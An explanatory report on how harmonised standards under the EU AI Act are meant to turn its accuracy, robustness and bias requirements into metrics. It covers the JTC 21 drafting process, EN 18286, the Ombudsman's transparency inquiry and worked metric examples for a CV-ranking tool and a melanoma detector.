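# Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act: turning requirements on accuracy, robustness and bias into metrics

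## The AI Act's requirements and the standards meant to give them content

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems alone or under light transparency duties. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems, which fall between these two groups, only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and robustness. The Act states those requirements in general terms. The technical detail is to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

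An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways, according to *AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. It can be a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. Software that scores CVs to help a recruiter choose which applicants to consider falls under Annex III.

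The ranking program falls under Annex III. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines class tools that "score, rank or shortlist candidates" as high-risk, and cover freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. The high-risk class excludes systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. But a tool that does materially influence the decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

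### What the provider must show

The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and places it on the EU market under its own name. Three articles of the Act matter most for accuracy, robustness and bias.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to identify the risks that the program could pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a ranking tool, the obvious risk is that it shuts people out of work for bad or discriminatory reasons. The provider must then estimate the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life as new data come in. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable".

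Article 9 also contains the most direct reference to measurement. Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Because these must be defined in advance, a provider cannot run the test first and then decide what counts as a pass. Article 9 does not specify which metrics or thresholds to use.

*Article 10*, in the same European Commission edition, covers data. A ranking program typically learns from records of past applicants and what became of them. Those records must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also fit the setting of use, so a provider that trained its program on applicants in one country would need to show that the data suit another country before selling it there. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely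 to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds.

These requirements apply to the data sets. Article 10 sets no limit on how far the program's shortlisting rates for men and women may differ. Checking a program for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. A new Article 4a lets providers use such data in exceptional cases, but only where strictly necessary and under six conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

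*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a CV with an unusual layout or a scan with garbled dates. Cybersecurity includes resistance to inputs designed to make the model err, such as flattering text that an applicant hides in white letters on a white page. If the program goes on learning after sale, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the program's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

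None of the three articles names a metric or gives a number. Their operative words are "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable". Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, together with metrology and benchmarking bodies, but it leaves that work for later and sets no value. The vagueness is understandable, because the same articles apply to a safety component in a lift and to a CV filter, and no single error rate would make sense for both.

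### Metrics, pass marks and proxies

An invented example shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose the provider tests its program on 1,000 old applications, 100 of them from people experienced recruiters had judged suitable. The program shortlists 150 people, including 80 of the 100 suitable ones.

A metric is a defined quantity computed from a system's behaviour on data. Suppose a program shortlists 150 applicants, including 80 of the 100 who are suitable. Its recall, the share of suitable applicants it finds, is 80%. Its precision, the share of the shortlist that is suitable, is about 53%. Both figures describe the same program, so a seller could publish only the higher one.

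A pass mark, or threshold, is the value of a metric that a system must reach. The program's measured recall of 80% would pass a threshold of 75% but fail one of 85%. The Act refers to "probabilistic thresholds", presumably because any test uses a sample. If the test included only 100 suitable applicants, a program with a measured recall of 80% could have a true recall in the low seventies. A provider that had promised "at least 75%, with 95% confidence" would therefore fail with this result, even though it would pass a plain 75% threshold.

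A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the law is meant to ensure. Here the law is meant to ensure that applicants get a fair and competent assessment, but the test measures agreement with past recruiters. If those recruiters tended to pass over older applicants, a program that does the same will have high recall, and the bias will go unnoticed until someone checks the applicants' ages.

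Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. People who benefit from a high score look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways don't improve what the score is meant to indicate. In the example, a provider could reach 100% recall by having the program shortlist all 1,000 applicants, but the recruiter would still have to review every one of them. Raising a score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to indicate is called gaming.

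### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

The AI Act divides the work between law and standards in a way that dates from 1985, when the EU's "New Approach" began. Under this approach, according to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to European standards. An essential requirement is a result that the law demands without prescribing the technical means. For example, the law requires that small children not choke on loose parts of toys, and a standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder that no loose part may fit inside.

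Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may demonstrate compliance in some other way. The incentive to use them comes from Article 40, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. Once the Commission cites a standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard also conforms to the Act's requirements. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply.

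The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A standard on testing image recognition would create no presumption for the maker of a program that reads CVs, nor would a standard on how a company organises its quality checks create a presumption that the company's product is accurate. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

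The Commission has requested standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management by providers
- conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before sale

Bias has no area of its own and comes in mainly through datasets.

The Joint Research Centre advised against counting on the accuracy standard to supply the numbers that Article 15 lacks. It said standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, though standards for particular types, such as language processing or computer vision, can be more specific. In its view, the main aim should be general rules which ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

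That is closer to a process standard, which lays down steps to carry out and document, than to a performance standard, which lays down a result to reach. For the ranking program, a performance standard would give the required recall, whereas a process standard would leave the provider to choose 75% itself and assemble the evidence that 75% is good enough. A process standard suits a law that covers such different products, but it depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the evidence.

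### The bodies that write the standards

The Commission addressed its request to CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. The two had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and it now drafts the standards for the Act. Denmark's national standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. Experts join through the standards body of their own country. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a JTC 21 presentation to national governments circulated by the Council of the EU, reports that participants come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and non-governmental organisations. The participants have to agree on the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.

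Committees outside the legislature therefore write the details of a public law, and how open those committees are to outsiders is still debated. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in their work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026).

The corresponding international organisations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42. The European and international systems overlap a good deal. JTC 21 identifies and adopts suitable SC 42 standards, and the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt it in full.

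An international standard gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if the European bodies adopt it as a European standard and the Commission then cites it. A provider that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, must still prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and it requested a new European standard instead.

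The mismatch is in aims as well as vocabulary. The Joint Research Centre observed that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals. In the hiring example, these two aims favour different metrics. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little when the program overlooks a fifth of them, as long as the shortlist is strong, so it would care mostly about precision. Recall matters more to the twenty suitable people the program missed.

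### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products covered by Annex I. The standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, so legislators postponed the rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives both delays as reasons. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, including the ranking program, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. These dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

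A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, even if only one unit was sold before the rules applied. A ranking program launched in 2026 and not significantly changed could therefore still be sold in 2029 without meeting Articles 9, 10 or 15. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products that the Act regulates directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

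The first citation came in October 2026, for EN 18286:2026, the new standard on quality management. The trade site Ingenieros.es reported the Commission's announcement in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Every other standard was still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The provider of the ranking program therefore had a cited standard for quality management but none for measuring accuracy, robustness or bias.

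## How a requirement becomes a standard with legal effect

The procedure that gives a European standard legal effect starts with a request from the Commission. The private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then write the standard, put the draft out for comment, vote on it and publish it. Finally, the Commission assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it. A standard can fail at any of these stages, but the main problem with the AI Act's standards so far has been delay.

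### The request

A standardisation request is a Commission decision that specifies what the standards bodies are to write. A committee of national representatives gives its opinion first. CEN and CENELEC may then accept or refuse the request. If they had refused the current one, it would have ceased to apply.

The Commission has made two standardisation requests for the AI Act. M/593 dates from May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, so JTC 21 started from a bill that legislators were still changing. M/613, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), replaced it and covers the same ten areas but follows the Act's final text.

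M/613 set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for CEN and CENELEC to deliver everything, about ten weeks after the Commission signed it. This was an extension, because the two bodies had reported significant delays in September 2024. They missed the new deadline too. The first draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

In most areas, M/613 requires CEN and CENELEC to cover every element of the corresponding article of the Act. The standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", but the annex also allows JTC 21 to base specifications on process or methodology. The Commission asks for specific accuracy metrics for certain systems, but only "where justified".

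The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as accepted good practice rather than the latest research. A bias test that hardly any company has used would probably not qualify, even if it looks promising in a few papers. Where the standards cannot cover each intended purpose of an AI system, they must at least give the provider a range of technical options to choose from.

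### Drafting, and the international texts

JTC 21 divides the drafting among working groups, which proceed by consensus. A draft can therefore stall for months without anyone voting against it.

In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows EU law and meets the Act's requirements.

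In February 2025, six months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts at once. They found serious problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international standards, but M/613 permits it to use an ISO or IEC text as a basis only if the text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet this condition, partly because "risk" has a different meaning there than in the Act.

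ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation weighs against its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For the company that sells the CV-ranking program, the possible loss of a large client is a risk under the ISO definition but not under the Act's.

A European standard can still incorporate international standards. If a harmonised standard requires the use of another standard with a different focus, M/613 requires the foreword and an annex to point out the difference, and readers to interpret that other standard's provisions in light of the Act.

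### Enquiry, comments and vote

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC send it out for Enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Anyone can comment through these bodies, including a company or charity with no seat on JTC 21. If the vote is negative, the draft goes back to JTC 21. After a positive vote, JTC 21 normally works through the comments, revises the text and submits it to a Formal Vote, in which the national bodies accept or reject it. If they accept it, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

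In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this route for the AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry. A draft with a positive Enquiry result could skip the Formal Vote. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

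Some of JTC 21's experts objected to the plan. It reduced their influence, since a working group that used to agree on a text line by line would now comment on one that a few colleagues had finished. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said the Enquiry would remain open to all, and that it had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests.

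That defence is stronger for the drafting group than for the skipped vote. Outsiders can still comment during the Enquiry, but without a Formal Vote, JTC 21 will address their comments only in the next version of the standard. For example, a statistician might point out that a draft's bias test is unreliable for small ethnic groups. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the published standard will include the faulty test, and the Commission could cite the standard while JTC 21 is still correcting it.

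### Assessment and citation

Before citing a published standard, the Commission checks whether it gives the protection the Act requires and meets the terms of the request. The Commission often relies on outside consultants for this check in other fields, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff, with support from the Joint Research Centre.

The reviewers work from a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This last criterion fits the AI Act poorly because much of the Act governs what providers do, and a standard on quality management can hardly avoid setting requirements for a company.

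The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, but cannot rewrite it. The Commission says late rejections and further revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants, which is one reason its officials now take part from the start. The courts have also pushed it towards closer involvement. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about crushed rock used in Irish buildings, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail.

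As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

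### EN 18286 and its Annex ZA

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the only one written for the AI Act that has completed the whole procedure. Its Enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it eight and a half months later, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it three months after that, on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

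EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the rules and records by which the provider controls its own work. It applies to every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists governance, life cycle control and documentation among the standard's subjects, and links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system.

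In EN 18286, the annex that sets the limits of the presumption of conformity is Annex ZA. M/613 lays down what annexes of this kind, which it calls "Annex Z", must contain:

- They must show which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. The standard's structure must also separate the clauses needed for compliance from the rest.
- They must identify any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part.
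- If a definition differs from the one in the Act, they must say so and state that the Act's definition prevails.

A clause in a standard might require the provider to have a written procedure for testing its program. Article 17 requires test procedures, so if Annex ZA lists the clause against that part of Article 17, a provider that follows the clause can rely on the presumption of conformity for that part. The provider gets no presumption under Article 15, however carefully it follows the procedure.

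M/613 also bars a standard from claiming to cover legal requirements through a clause that merely refers to another standard addressing them. EN 18286 could not, for example, claim to cover Article 9 just by telling providers to follow the separate standard on risk management, which JTC 21 had yet to finish. The Commission wants standards to avoid chains of references, in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third.

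### The drafts that matter for measurement

In October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline listed the remaining standards as "in development", a status that can cover anything from an early committee text to a draft already out for Enquiry.

| Draft | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development, October 2026 |
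| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (earlier title: Accuracy and robustness) | 13 | In development, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Probably human oversight | 14 | In development, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Registered August 2026; in development |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Registered August 2026; in development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | 15 | In development, October 2026 |
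| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Enquiry opened October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, October 2026 |

The number 18229-2 refers to different drafts in older and newer sources. JTC 21 originally planned prEN 18229 in two parts, with part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covering accuracy and robustness. Later lists give part 2 the title "Transparency", and in August 2026 separate parts appeared for accuracy (part 4) and robustness (part 5). JTC 21 probably split the two broad drafts into five narrower ones and renumbered them. An article from 2025 that discusses accuracy under "18229-2" is therefore about work that now continues in part 4.

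The reason for the split is less certain. M/613 treats accuracy and robustness as separate areas, and the Commission's reviewers had criticised the structure and scope of the drafts. Narrow parts are also easier to match to the Act, and a dispute over robustness tests no longer has to delay the part on accuracy. However, the parts may become inconsistent with each other. M/613 already requires the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be coherent, since a single article of the Act covers all three.

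The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is already open for public comment, and in that respect work on bias is ahead of work on accuracy. Napolitano (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft's interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means, and that now is the time to debate it. The timing matters more if the draft skips the Formal Vote, because the Enquiry would then be the national bodies' last vote on the text.

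EN 18286 took just under a year to go from Enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard in September or October 2027, about two months before the duties begin for Annex III systems such as the ranking program. A draft that entered Enquiry after mid-December 2026 would, at that pace, be cited only after the duties had begun. Skipping the Formal Vote may save some time, but accuracy and robustness raise harder technical questions than quality management does.

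M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, when CEN and CENELEC will probably still be working on the bias standard. The Commission will presumably have to extend the request again, as it did in 2025.

The AI standards are not especially slow by the usual pace of European standardisation. In October 2026, the Commission proposed new rules to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to citation. Legislators set dates for the AI Act that the standards system would have struggled to meet in any field.

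### Who sits on the committee

The public cannot find out who most of JTC 21's experts work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what, or the speaker's employer, unless the speaker consents or the official minutes record it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that people who write rules with legal effect should disclose their affiliations. It also wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

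The European Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on the committee's make-up. It pointed to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

This figure is inconclusive because it comes from a questionnaire whose results can only be seen after logging in, and because it counts "independents" as non-industry. If some of them are consultants with corporate clients, industry's share could be much larger, but only the disclosure the complainant requested would show this. It is also hard to tell from a head count who has time to write the drafts. The Commission's evaluation of the wider standards system found that organisations representing weaker interests struggle with the cost and length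 of the work.

Still, these organisations take an active part in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Groups concerned with children's rights, equality and the auditing of algorithms also take part. The EU helps fund much of this work. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but these sums cover standardisation in all fields.

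The Commission also defends the presence of industry, arguing that technical specifications need people with technical experience and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against exclusion but a weaker one against disclosure, since a company's engineer could name their employer and continue drafting.

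### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into whether the Commission had done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The complaint concerned membership as well as the agendas and minutes of JTC 21's meetings, which are not public.

The Commission answered that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and that the department in charge neither received the agendas and minutes directly nor held documents showing the experts' affiliations. But it also said that five officials from that department have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform. There may be a legal difference between holding a document and having access to it, but the answer is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to read the minutes.

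In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN-CENELEC cited its rule that working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work. It said it had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. It also noted that every draft goes through a public Enquiry.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained open, in a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

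The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviewed the substance of their texts before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions that it is not legally obliged to follow.

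The result supports the Commission's position on oversight and part of the complainant's position on secrecy. It also leaves a practical gap, because a reader of the bias draft can see which tests JTC 21 chose, but not which tests it considered and dropped, or who argued against them.

### Access to the finished texts

CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards, and national bodies sell them. The Court of Justice made this practice harder to defend with its ruling of 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*, case C-588/21 P. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure.

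The Commission accepts that it must now disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. It argues that a standard it has not cited has no legal effect and so is not part of EU law. It therefore holds that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that it must refuse access to preparatory material because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anjinho noted in the April letter that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to documents about the process.

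The distinction means that readers have a right of access only once a text is final, when they can no longer influence it. The Enquiry partly makes up for this. Greece's standards body, for example, put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) online.

By the Commission's criterion, EN 18286 has been disclosable since 14 October 2026, and anyone may ask the Commission for a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents. Shops still sell it, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), offers the complete PDF for download after purchase. One standard is a minor expense for a small company, but a provider that wants a presumption of conformity across Articles 9 to 15 will also need most of the drafts in the table and any other standards they refer to.

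## Measuring accuracy

Until the standard on accuracy exists, providers have to decide for themselves what to measure under Article 15. The word "accuracy" is little help because it has a wider meaning in the Act than in statistics. In its standardisation request, the European Commission defines accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" that its makers had in mind. The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of all answers that are correct, which is only one of several possible metrics.

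A program can have high statistical accuracy and still be useless at its task. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could reach a similar figure by classifying everyone as healthy.

### The confusion matrix and the metrics

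Suppose 10,000 people have their skin checked and 20 of them have melanoma. A detector flags 18 of the 20, and it correctly clears 95% of the healthy people. A confusion matrix sorts the results into four groups:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 18 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| No melanoma | 499 false positives (FP) | 9,481 true negatives (TN) | 9,980 |

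Most of the common metrics come from these four counts. The next table compares the detector with a worthless program that answers "no melanoma" every time.

| Metric | Formula | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3.5% | undefined, no alarms |
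| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 6.7% | 0% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Probability that a random melanoma case scores higher than a random healthy one | 0.925 | 0.5 |

Many programs produce a score, and someone picks a cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms for every possible cut-off. This area equals the probability in the table, with ties counting half. A perfect program has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. The detector's AUC is 0.925 if it gives only a yes or a no.

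The worthless program scores almost five percentage points higher than the detector on statistical accuracy. The detector's main weakness is precision, since only about one alarm in 29 is correct. Whether that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm leads to a dermatologist's appointment, 517 appointments find 18 melanomas, which is far better than examining all 10,000 people. Such low precision would be unacceptable if each alarm led straight to surgery.

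The Associated Press headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite for the app gives its accuracy "in ruling out cancer" as 99.8%, which is a different claim again. Among the people whom the detector clears, 99.98% are healthy, compared with 99.8% for the program that always answers "no". Without knowing how many of the app's users have cancer, a reader cannot judge how good the app's figure is.

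### Selecting a metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that seemingly technical choices about measurement involve judgements about which harms matter. They analyse how metrics are chosen and balanced against each other, what data they rely on, and what values are acceptable. This last choice is discussed in the section on pass marks.

Statistical accuracy is a bad metric for melanoma detection because melanoma is rare and the two kinds of error do unequal harm. A false alarm causes a patient some worry and takes up some of a clinic's time, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. The same two problems arise in fraud detection and in predicting reoffending.

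Rarity is the easier problem. A provider can report results separately for sick and healthy people, or use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Balanced accuracy is 92.5% for the detector and 50% for the program that always answers "no", so it correctly ranks the detector higher.

Errors that do unequal harm are harder to handle. A provider could count each missed melanoma as U times as bad as a false alarm. The detector avoids 18 misses but raises 499 false alarms, so it beats the program that always answers "no" only if U is greater than about 28. Statistical accuracy counts both errors equally, which sets U at 1. Most people would set it well above 28, but as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, using any such number assumes that one can weigh a death against a clinic's workload, which some ethicists reject.

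The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to accuracy with two worked examples. In one, an imagined provider chooses AUC to measure the accuracy of a program that sorts true complaints from false ones. AUC is an odd choice here because the risk is that the program classifies a true complaint as false. How often that happens depends on the cut-off in use, whereas AUC summarises performance across all cut-offs. The provider also publishes the confusion matrix, which shows how many true complaints the program classified as false at the cut-off in use.

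The other example, a program that ranks employees for promotion, is close to the CV-ranking program. AESIA picks discounted cumulative gain, a metric for ordered lists. In its usual form, each suitable applicant adds 1 / log₂(position + 1) to the total, so one in first place adds 1, one in third place adds 0.5 and one in fifteenth place adds 0.25. This weighting suits a recruiter who reads from the top and may stop early, but it serves the applicant in fifteenth place less well, since being overlooked harms that person as much as anyone else.

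### Balancing several metrics

A provider can usually raise recall by lowering the cut-off, but precision then tends to fall. A provider that wants one number to reflect both can use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

The CV-ranking program had a precision of 53% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 64%. A second program with the two figures reversed would have the same F1, but it would miss 47 out of 100 suitable applicants, while the first misses 20. The F1 score alone doesn't show this difference.

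There is a more general version with an adjustable weight, β:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 give more weight to recall. With β set at 2, the original program scores 73% and the rival 57%. This separates them, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the effect of β is not linear. Even a provider that knows exactly how much more it values recall will struggle to choose the right β, and an auditor will struggle to infer the provider's priorities from a published score. A weighted sum is easier to interpret, although it too becomes hard to follow when it includes many metrics.

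The most transparent option is to report each metric separately. The provider must still set priorities by deciding how strict to be on each one, but an outsider can see that decision. The Act's Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, requires separate accuracy figures for specific groups of people. It does not require separate figures for each metric, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning may apply.

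### Representative data

A metric depends on the test data as well as the program. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has melanoma, the same detector's precision rises from 3.5% to 82%. On a collection of images with equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, it would be 95%. A provider that tested on the image collection and advertised 95% precision would badly mislead a family doctor.

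Test sets rich in rare cases are common because they help to estimate recall. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, discuss programs that inspect the highest-risk medical devices, such as stents and heart valves, for manufacturing defects. Good practice in testing these programs is to make 25–50% of the test units defective, using artificial defects if real ones are too scarce. This gives a sound estimate of recall, provided the artificial defects resemble real ones. The provider must then recalculate precision for the defect rate on the production line.

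To keep a test set representative, developers often use stratified sampling, which gives each part of the data the same proportions of, say, men and women or sick and healthy people. This is difficult with several traits at once. Two sexes, five age bands, five skin types and two diagnoses make 100 combinations, and a dataset with only 20 melanomas will leave many of them empty. Developers then tend to preserve the proportions for each trait but not for the combinations, so poor results for older women with dark skin, for example, may go unnoticed.

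Less obvious properties of the data also matter, such as which camera took each photograph and how difficult each case is. When a data set holds several photographs of each patient, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing it by patient instead of by image. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the program performs on patients whose photographs it was trained on.

In AESIA's official example of the complaints program, the provider collects complaints from every territory in equal proportion, "to avoid population size biases". This gives good estimates for each territory, but a national figure from such a sample would give a small province as much weight as Madrid, unless the provider reweighted it by the number of complaints.

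### Sampling error

Any test covers a limited number of cases, so its result is partly luck. A 95% confidence interval expresses this as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the textbook approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

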